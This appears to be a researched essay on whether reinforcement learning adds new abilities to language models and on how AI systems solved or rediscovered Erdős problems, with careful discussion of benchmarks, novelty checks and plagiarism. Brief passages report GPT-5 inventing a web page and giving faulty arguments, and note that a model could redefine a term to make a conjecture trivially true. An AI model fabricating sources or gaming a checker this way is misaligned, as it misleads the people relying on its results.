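Suppose 2 of 100 attempts are correct. Pass@1 is then 2 percent. A random selection of 50 attempts fails only if both correct ones are among the 50 left out. The chance of that is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25 percent, so pass@50 is about 75 percent.

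This is why a weak model can catch up with a strong one. On a test with two problems, the starting model might solve each in 2 of 100 attempts. After training, it might solve the first in 60 of 100 attempts and never solve the second. Its average pass@1 would rise from 2 to 30 percent, but its average pass@50 would fall from 75 to 50 percent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The table shows how one model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored over the course of training on competition mathematics. The scores are for problems it didn't train on.

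| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that training sharpens existing abilities but doesn't add new ones. However, their results on a sample of programming problems include one that only the trained model solved.

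A model given many attempts could reach a correct answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems, after they removed those that were easy to guess, and for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems. Those samples are small, but results on programming problems support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

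Yue and colleagues also tested a model that the company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, a technique called *distillation*. Its pass@k was well above the starting model's at every *k* they tested, so the small model could learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it.

### Tasks the starting model never solves

Whether training has added an ability can only be judged for a stated number of attempts. With enough attempts, picking tokens at random would produce any proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gives each correct token of a 50-token program a one-in-two chance, it will write the whole program about once in 2⁵⁰ (roughly a quadrillion) attempts. Training that makes the model write the program every time has, for any practical purpose, added the ability.

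In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks well beyond the starting model's ability. They invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of tasks, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

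Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but it got the model to produce an occasional complete solution. They then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1 percent of the problems. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and by the end it was solving essentially all of them.

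This is hard to describe as sharpening. The partial credit did involve human help, because someone had to write test cases that reward useful progress, but it didn't show the model a solution. But on a harder family of Manufactoria tasks, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

Another reply to Yue is that longer training can add abilities. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which prolonged training extended a model's abilities on puzzles the starting model did badly on. But Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 kept falling as training continued, so more steps alone aren't enough to add abilities.

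### New combinations and new strategies

An ability can also be new because it combines old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 5 and 7 can reach 22 with 3 × 5 + 7. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on, and expressions with structures they hadn't seen.

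*Composition-RL* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics problems chained so that each needs the answer to the one before. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of problems got 69 percent of chains of three right, compared with 40 percent when it was trained on single problems. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that became good at finding greatest common divisors and the roots of polynomials got no better at problems that needed both skills.

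Sun and colleagues sorted their results using Boden's distinction between exploring a style of thinking and transforming it. After learning to write simulations of bouncing balls, their model could combine features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving container, in 60 to 70 percent of cases, up from almost none. Its score stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* found much the same for new strategies in mathematics. So the added abilities in these studies are mostly extensions and combinations of old methods.

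### What the experiments of 2026 add

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the fall in pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it at least once in 256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Most ordinary training is on problems like this, where further training can't raise pass@256 but still concentrates the model's answers on the solutions it already produces most often.

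When the researchers followed individual problems, they found that the trained model solved some that the starting model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the starting model had solved, so the total fell. Some of the gains may be luck, because a problem that a model solves on average once in 500 attempts has a 60 percent chance of going unsolved in 256. A second experiment is more convincing, because pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests when the researchers trained only on problems with no correct attempt among eight. Their method, unlike standard GRPO, penalises wrong attempts even when all eight fail, so the model can still learn what to avoid.

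Cai and colleagues overcame the same obstacle by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method is useful in practice, but the results don't show what a model can discover alone, because some of the new ideas may have come from the teacher.

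Other results favour sharpening. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already solved them 23.5 percent of the time on a single try, so they were not far beyond its ability. In another model, short training mostly improved the format of the answers, so the checker could find them. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when the researchers ignored format in scoring.

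*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) makes the most emphatic claim, that reinforcement learning "does not expand" a model's abilities. Its evidence is a model whose pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the number solved fell from 20 to 19, and a difference of one problem is much too small to support a general claim.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of what training changes. On 120 AIME problems, their trained model scored 19.8 percent with a single attempt per problem and the starting model scored 10.3 percent, but the two tied at 256 attempts. They then had the starting model write the solutions, using the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This affected only about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the starting model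 begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 percent of it.

The starting model wrote 96 percent of each solution, which looks like strong support for sharpening, but a few decisions can change everything that follows. Crudely imitating those decisions, by forcing the starting model to write "Wait" at set points as the trained model often did when checking its work, cut the starting model's accuracy by more than half. The mixed system solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model, so the trained model had learned something useful that its own pass@256 didn't show. The mixed system's lead over the starting model, about 6 points, could still be chance.

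These studies suggest that standard reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities the starting model already had, but that it can add new ones when the model gets some useful signal from problems it can't yet solve. All the studies used fairly small models, mostly with fewer than 15 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the starting versions of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those widely used models.

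### Sutton's argument about generative AI

In June 2026 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, argued that ordinary generative AI can't make scientific discoveries. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he used an old joke about a paper whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good. A generative model learns from examples and produces things that resemble them, so the examples usually deserve the credit when its output is good. Truly novel output goes beyond the examples, which is called hallucination when the model is answering a factual question. Sutton thinks the model lacks a way to evaluate its own results and develop them.

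Sutton's argument covers systems that learn only by imitating examples: language models fresh from pretraining, models then fine-tuned only on good responses, and most image and video generators. Sutton exempts AlphaZero, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code, and accepts that some language models have additions that make them more than generative AI. The models that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 were trained partly with reinforcement learning, so those proofs don't refute the argument. Sutton also exempts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That exemption is stranger, because AlphaFold learned mainly from shapes that scientists had already determined.

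The pass@k experiments support Sutton on evaluation. On the 2024 AIME, Zhang's starting model produced a correct answer to 11 of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts, but its most frequent answer was correct for only five. So on at least six problems, the model produced the correct answer but a vote among its attempts didn't select it. The researchers could identify those answers as correct only because they had the answer key, which nobody has for an open problem.

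Sutton's claim about novelty is weaker. A model can learn a method from its examples and use it to get a result that is new and correct, as with the five-digit product. Many discoveries apply a known method to a new case, so a model could in principle make such a discovery without reinforcement learning, though someone else might have to recognise it.

Yue's findings strengthen this objection. If reinforcement learning only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, then the good ideas came from the imitation stage, and the checker picked them out. A pretrained model could then also make discoveries, given thousands of attempts and a program to test each one. Sutton could reply that such a system is no longer pure generative AI, since the program does the evaluating. That seems right, but it means discovery is limited by what anyone can check rather than by what these models can produce.

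## Seven hundred Erdős problems: checking afterwards whether an AI solution was new

Mathematicians can check a model's proof line by line without an answer key. To find out whether the proof is new, they have to search the mathematical literature, which for Paul Erdős's problems has often been harder than checking the proof.

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. Some became famous, but many attracted little attention. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website in 2023, partly because it was hard to track which people had already solved. In August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

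Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that calling one of these problems "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one. It doesn't mean that anyone tried hard to solve the problem.

### The ten problems of October 2025

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney would once have searched Google but instead asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. An ordinary search would have been slow, because the problem comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5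 Pro found the solution on its first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more problems and partial results on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil's post later disappeared. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports Bloom's explanation that "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution. Sellke's wording was therefore accurate, but Weil had presented the results of a literature search as ten new discoveries.

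The search was still impressive. The 1984 paper that settles problem 515 doesn't mention Erdős or the problem. It proves a theorem about a broad class of functions called subharmonic, and the solution follows once the reader recognises that the logarithm of the function in the problem is subharmonic. The solution to problem 1043 is a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in a 1959 paper written in German. GPT-5 translated and explained the German proofs so that the researchers could check them.

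### Aletheia's answers to 700 problems

Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think and includes a *verifier*, which checks whether proposed solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose are correct. Answers to 212 of the problems passed this check as potentially correct.

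Human mathematicians then graded those 212 answers. They left 12 undecided, in some cases because the question was open-ended, and reached a verdict on the other 200.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread or faulty version of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the problem as Erdős intended it | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the graded answers were wrong even though the verifier had passed them. The team didn't have enough experts to grade the answers the verifier rejected, so nobody knows how many of those were good.

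The 50 answers in the middle row are correct mathematics, but mostly trivial. Bloom's site explains its conventions for technical terms, but the researchers hadn't given Aletheia that explanation. Aletheia often chose a legitimate meaning that Erdős didn't intend, which could make the problem easy. In other cases, the site's statement omitted a condition, or Erdős had misstated the problem. Aletheia's solution to problem 75 was correct and not trivial, but outside experts told the team that the problem statement was flawed, even though the site had copied it accurately from a paper by Erdős.

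Even the verdict "correct" involved some judgement. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted a step that the solution justified by "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth thought this justification too vague. They argued and never agreed, so the published paper uses a solution from a different run.

### The four classes

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 remaining answers by how they related to earlier work.

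| Class | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Gave a correct solution, but people later found one in the literature | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Literature identification | Found that someone had already published a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

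Only the four solutions in the first two classes count as new. The team thinks none of them would make a research paper alone. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The best of the four is the solution to problem 1051, which the team tentatively calls "slightly non-trivial". Aletheia, Gemini Deep Think and human mathematicians later extended it into a research paper.

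Problem 333 belongs to the last class. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to it that GPT-5.2 had produced for Barreto and a friend, Liam Price. Barreto believed this was the first time a language model had solved, entirely by itself, an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours, a user called KoishiChan replied that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. The correction came from Feng's team, which had learned of the paper when Aletheia found it earlier in December. Barreto, who is also a coauthor of the Aletheia study, admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

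### How nine new solutions became four

At one point the team thought that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. The number fell as they searched the literature themselves, as outside experts read the solutions privately, and again after publication. It fell each time because somebody found earlier work, not because of a mistake in the mathematics. Feng and colleagues describe the last step, investigating earlier solutions and what each problem really meant, as the longest and most arduous part of the project.

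Problem 935 changed class after publication. It concerns *powerful* numbers, in which every prime factor appears at least twice, such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 = 3 × 3. One part of the problem is whether the powerful part of a product of consecutive numbers can become arbitrarily large compared with the square of the first number. Aletheia used pairs of consecutive powerful numbers, such as 8 and 9 or 288 and 289, which come from solutions of the equation *x*² − 8*y*² = 1. It then showed that the number after such a pair can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime, which proves that the answer is yes.

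Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that this question was almost identical to one in problem 367. Van Doorn had posted the same construction in a comment on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, twelve days before the Aletheia run began. Aletheia's underlying model had a training cutoff earlier than the comment, and the log of Aletheia's work showed that it hadn't opened the page.

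This is the study's best evidence of a true rediscovery, because Aletheia could hardly have copied van Doorn's comment. But Aletheia and van Doorn may both have combined the same well-known parts. Feng and colleagues rate the argument as an exercise for graduate students and say that experts certainly know it.

Aletheia produced its own solution to eight of the 13 problems, but people have since found earlier solutions to four of those eight. Feng and colleagues think that humans may also have solved the other four, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, without bothering to publish the solutions. They therefore treat four as an upper limit on the number of new solutions. In their experience, human mathematicians very rarely repeat published work in this way. They suggest that it happens often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because many of these solutions are so simple that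 nobody would have noticed them if a human had written them.

### Problem 397 and the Chinese olympiad team

Write *c*(*m*) for the number of ways to choose *m* things from 2*m*. The first few values are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of these numbers equal, with no number used twice. Aletheia proved that there are infinitely many, by finding a formula that works for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards:

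*c*(*k*) × *c*(2*k* − 2) × *c*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 2) = *c*(*k* − 1) × *c*(2*k*) × *c*(8*k*² − 8*k* + 1)

For *k* = 3, this becomes

*c*(3) × *c*(4) × *c*(50) = *c*(2) × *c*(6) × *c*(49)

*c*(*x*) is always 2(2*x* − 1)/*x* times *c*(*x* − 1), so *c*(50) is exactly 3.96 times *c*(49). Dividing both sides by *c*(49) leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 on the left and 6 × 924 on the right, and both equal 5,544.

Before Feng and colleagues published, other people obtained the same solution from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof tool made by the company Harmonic. The problem then turned out to be essentially the same as a question in a 2012 test used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a web forum discussion of the test, one commenter calls the question "too easy".

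Both AI systems could have trained on that forum or on one of the many collections of olympiad solutions. They found the same rather odd formula, which is some evidence that they did, though not strong evidence, since there may be only one natural way to make the factors cancel. Either way, a problem set to Chinese school students in an exam was still listed as an open research problem 13 years later.

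### Problem 1089 and a remark from 1981

Problem 1089 is about how many points it takes to guarantee a given number of different distances between them. On a flat page, four points guarantee at least two different distances, because three points can all be the same distance apart, as in an equilateral triangle, but four cannot. Let *g* be the smallest number of points that guarantees at least *n* different distances in *d* dimensions. The problem is to determine how *g* grows, and in particular whether *g*/*d*ⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as *d* increases. Aletheia proved that for *n* of 2 or more, this ratio approaches 1/(*n* − 1)!, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1.

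For three distances, the limit is one half. Aletheia constructed a set of points with only two distances between them by taking all the strings of *d* + 1 zeros and ones that contain exactly two ones, and treating each string as a list of coordinates. Two different strings either have a one in the same place or they don't, so only two distances occur. The points fit into *d* dimensions because their coordinates always add up to 2. In 100 dimensions there are 5,050 of them, and a 1983 theorem by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton limits any such set in 100 dimensions to 5,151 points. Guaranteeing a third distance therefore takes between 5,051 and 5,152 points, and dividing by 100² gives a ratio between 0.505 and 0.515.

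The team's experts eventually found the answer in a remark in a 1981 paper by the same Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's log has no record of it opening that paper, but the 1983 sequel appears there many times. This counts as an independent rediscovery under the definitions of Feng and colleagues, who nevertheless call it a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism.

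They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Aletheia cited the 1983 theorem for the upper limit, and the rest of the proof is a short construction and a routine calculation, so a capable model could have worked out the answer from the sequel without having seen the remark.

### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues use the term *subconscious plagiarism* for a model reproducing something it learned in training without crediting the source. This doesn't require any intent to deceive. The model may have nothing in its parameters that connects the argument to whoever first published it.

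In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe what seems to be an example. They had wondered for years how many tests a code needs to exclude a certain family of patterns built from *n* points, a problem in coding theory. GPT-5 first gave the answer as about *n*, with several faulty arguments and a made-up web page where one of them had supposedly asked the question. When they objected, it produced an elegant and correct proof that the code needs at least *n*/2 tests, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that this many are enough, and were excited to have the exact answer.

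They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's half of the proof was identical to Alon's. On other attempts, GPT-5 had set up the problem the same way but reached weaker conclusions, which doesn't look like simple recitation. It could still have remembered only part of Alon's argument.

For the four rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's log to check that it hadn't taken the solution directly from the literature. The log records what the model wrote as it worked and the sources it looked up. If the model learned an argument during training, it can reproduce it without looking anything up, so the log may contain no trace of the source. The model may also have learned the argument from lecture notes or a forum post that repeats it without naming the original paper.

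Formal proof doesn't show whether a solution is new either. A program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before, so a copied proof passes just as well as an original one. Researchers also can't rely on searching existing formal proofs for matches, because mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean. A formal proof can also correctly prove the wrong statement, like many of the 50 answers that missed what Erdős meant.

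Asking the model about the question in a fresh conversation is easy and sometimes works. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the coding problem, it gave the answer and named Alon's theorem. But the researchers already knew about Alon's paper when they tried this. If the model had named no source, they would have learned very little.

### Problem 281: an old result by another route

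In January 2026, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281. The problem starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number on the list, one chooses a remainder and crosses out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by it. Suppose that practically nothing is left (the remaining numbers have density zero), whatever remainders one chooses. The problem asks whether some finite part of the list is then always enough to leave as small a share as one likes, whatever the remainders.

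The model's proof used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Soon afterwards KoishiChan, the user who had corrected the claim about problem 333, found a much shorter proof.

It relies on a theorem by the mathematician Claude Ambrose Rogers, which says that crossing out removes the smallest share of numbers when every chosen remainder is zero. With the list 2 and 4, for example, crossing out the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4 removes half of all whole numbers. Crossing out the multiples of 2 and the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 removes three quarters. So it is enough to solve the problem for multiples, and a result that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936 does that.

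Erdős posed the problem in 1980, apparently without noticing that it followed from that earlier work. A blog post by Tao, quoted in a discussion on Hacker News, explains how this could happen. Rogers never published the theorem himself, and it appears in print only on three pages of a 1966 textbook. Tao could find only three later works that cite it, and it doesn't seem to be available online. Tao also wrote to the number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum, who suspected that the wording of the problem had changed at some point.

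This case shows a weakness in a check that had become common on Bloom's site. After October 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began to record when language models had searched for an existing solution to a problem and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a record a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. But a model can't find a theorem that is missing from both its training data and the sources it can search.

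Problem 281 also differs from the rediscoveries in Aletheia's list because the old and new proofs are, in Tao's words, "rather different". The model evidently didn't copy the earlier proof, which used Rogers' theorem, although its ergodic argument could still have come from another source. The difference also gives a reader more reason to trust the result, since two proofs that use different ideas are unlikely to contain the same mistake. A model that repeats a published proof may repeat its errors.

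### Tao's record and the missing failures

Tao keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which volunteers help maintain. He first listed problem 281 in Section 1, for solutions with no known precedent. After KoishiChan's discovery, he moved it to Section 2, for AI solutions where a search had found earlier literature, according to a comment quoted on Hacker News. Feng and colleagues knew about the older route but kept problem 281 in their own table of new AI solutions, noting that the proof was different. The classifications differ because Tao sorts solutions by whether the result was already known, whereas Feng and colleagues credit a new proof.

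According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, an anonymous set of slides from June 2026, the wiki later recorded whether AI had worked alone, worked alongside existing literature, built on literature, or worked with humans. It also marked solutions as full, partial or incorrect, and carried a warning not to treat it as a benchmark.

A list of contributions can't show how often AI fails, because people rarely announce that they tried a problem and failed. If 100 people each give one open problem to a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will have a solution to announce. Tao (2026) therefore praised a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records failures as well as successes. The database suggested a true success rate of only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open at the time, that would still mean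 at least six solutions, though Tao added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easiest problems.

Aletheia's results were similar. It gave correct answers to 13 of 700 problems (1.9 percent) and apparently new ones to four (0.6 percent). The database's own figures need care because its host website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, marks a problem as "solved" based on a model's claim of a solution, even if no mathematician has checked it.

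Bloom similarly writes in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward changes to well-known techniques. Bloom makes an exception for a few later solutions to famous problems, such as the unit distance problem, on which mathematicians had already published numerous papers. An old solution to such a problem is much less likely to have gone unnoticed, because specialists working on it would have looked for one.

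## Problems no one had solved: what the AI proofs of 2026 show

A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody knew. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts the model's proof, the solution is also correct. This reasoning is attractive because nobody has to search the training data or write an answer key. But it depends on the problem really being open, which is safer to assume of a famous problem than an obscure one.

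Even if the problem was open, a reader of the proof doesn't know whether its method was new, how much people steered the model, or how many other problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom describe these gaps, mostly following a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao. They add that an open problem rules out only the crudest contamination, where the training data contains the full solution. The model may still have recombined published results, as mathematicians also do.

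### Three tests with no published answers

The First Proof project began in February 2026 with ten questions from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had already found short proofs but had never published them. Anyone could try the questions for a week before the organisers released the answers. The answers were therefore new to the models, although the mathematicians already had them, and everyone knew that the questions were solvable. However, a solution to one of the ten surfaced online.

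In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, so they knew how much help each system had received. Thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions without knowing which system had written each one. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission passed. The referees also judged novelty and the accuracy of citations, which no proof checker can do. However, all this work has to be repeated for every new system.

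FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of 50 unsolved problems from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that each problem comes with a computer program that checks proposed solutions in place of referees. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows and 668 columns in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a computer can check one almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

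Most open problems don't fit this format because they ask for a general proof rather than an object. Epoch estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the 50 have no solution of the required kind, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that AI systems had solved three of the 50 by early August 2026, mostly less interesting ones.

FrontierMath Erdős covers general proofs as well. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his website, looking for ones whose solution a person could publish in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A second program confirms that the model has settled the exact conjecture stated, because a model could otherwise redefine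 a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

Solutions to these problems will eventually enter training corpora. Epoch's remedy is to remove the problems that someone solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. But a problem stays in the set if someone has published only its key step. The set will also lose the problems that are easiest for AI, so a later model could score lower than an earlier one without being any worse at mathematics. For a fair comparison, Epoch would have to recalculate the earlier model's score on the same reduced set.

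Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the scores as of 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but that result didn't count because it cost $405.

### What the repeated attempts add

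A lead of two problems could be luck, so Epoch learned more from further, less systematic attempts in which it gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and varied the setup. The model solved five of the conjectures at least once. The table includes Bloom's first impression of how many of the successful arguments were really different.

| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra showed | Successful attempts | Different arguments |
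|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The largest of *n* numbers whose subsets all have different sums can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 74 | A graph that is close enough to two-colourable never needs more than three colours | 6 of 6 | 3 |
| 126 | The pairwise sums of *n* numbers have, between them, at least about √*n* different prime factors | 4 of 4 | 3 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 | 1 |
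| 571 | Every fraction from 1 up to 2 is the growth exponent for some forbidden two-colourable graph | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The model solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so those two successes weren't flukes. Its arguments also varied, which is evidence against memorization, because a model reproducing a stored proof would probably give the same one each time. Of its three arguments for problem 126, the weakest guarantees about *n*^(1/8) prime factors and the strongest about *n*^(1/2). For a million numbers, ignoring constant factors, that means about 6 prime factors versus 1,000.

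Epoch made 172 further attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved.

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has the proof that is easiest to follow. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, if *n* is at least *k*. When *k* is 3, the only tree is a path of two edges. A graph with more than *n*/2 edges must contain this path, because at most *n*/2 edges can join *n* points without two of them sharing a point.

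GPT-6 Astra's proof counts one thing in two ways. List the *n* points in any order, then mark a later point that shares an edge with the first. If the graph has *m* edges, there are exactly 2*m*(*n* − 1)! ways to do this, because either end of an edge can come first and the other *n* − 1 points can come in any order. The model then showed, by building up the tree one piece at a time, that a graph without the tree allows at most (*k* − 2)*n*! ways. So for such a graph

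2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!

and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Any graph with more edges must contain the tree.

Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It counts something in two ways, which is one of the most familiar techniques in combinatorics, but for more than sixty years apparently no one had thought to count this particular thing.

### Problem 1196: a different first step

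Experts have had longer to examine two results from the spring of 2026. The first is about *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are one example, and 6, 10 and 15 are another. Erdős proved in 1935 that if each member *a* has the weight 1/(*a* log *a*), the total weight of a primitive set can't exceed a fixed limit. In Problem 1196, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked whether the limit approaches 1 for sets whose members are all very large. The mathematician Jared Lichtman had brought the limit for such sets down to about 1.40. In April 2026 Liam Price, who had worked with Barreto on problem 333, obtained a proof of the full conjecture from GPT-5.4 Pro.

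Since Erdős's 1935 paper, proofs had usually started by assigning to each member *a* those of its multiples whose additional prime factors are all at least as large as the largest prime factor of *a*. In a primitive set, no number is assigned to two members, so the members' shares of the whole numbers add up to at most 1. For large numbers, the share of *a* is at least about 1/(1.78 × *a* log *a*). The weights 1/(*a* log *a*) therefore add up to at most about 1.78, and mathematicians then had to work hard to lower this bound.

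GPT-5.4 Pro started differently. Its argument, in the form that Lichtman, Tao, Price and others later published, uses a random walk that starts at a huge number and repeatedly divides it. For each prime power *pᵏ* that divides the current number *n*, the walk moves to *n*/*pᵏ* with probability log *p* / log *n*. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28 and by 3 with probability 0.44. These add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

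Every number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once. With a suitable starting point, the chance that the walk visits *a* is about 1/(*a* log *a*), which is the weight of *a*. The sum of these chances is the average number of visits to the set, so it can't exceed 1. This gives the required upper bound, apart from an error that tends to zero as the numbers grow.

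Both parts of the method are familiar, since the rule that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is in every course on prime numbers and random walks are just as standard. But Lichtman, Tao and their coauthors thought that researchers on primitive sets had overlooked the method since 1935. They also used it to solve other problems and to give a short proof of a well-known conjecture that Lichtman had first proved with a longer argument. A method that also solves other problems is better evidence of novelty than an expert's surprise.

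### The unit distance conjecture

The second result answers a question Erdős asked in 1946. If someone places *n* points on a flat page, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

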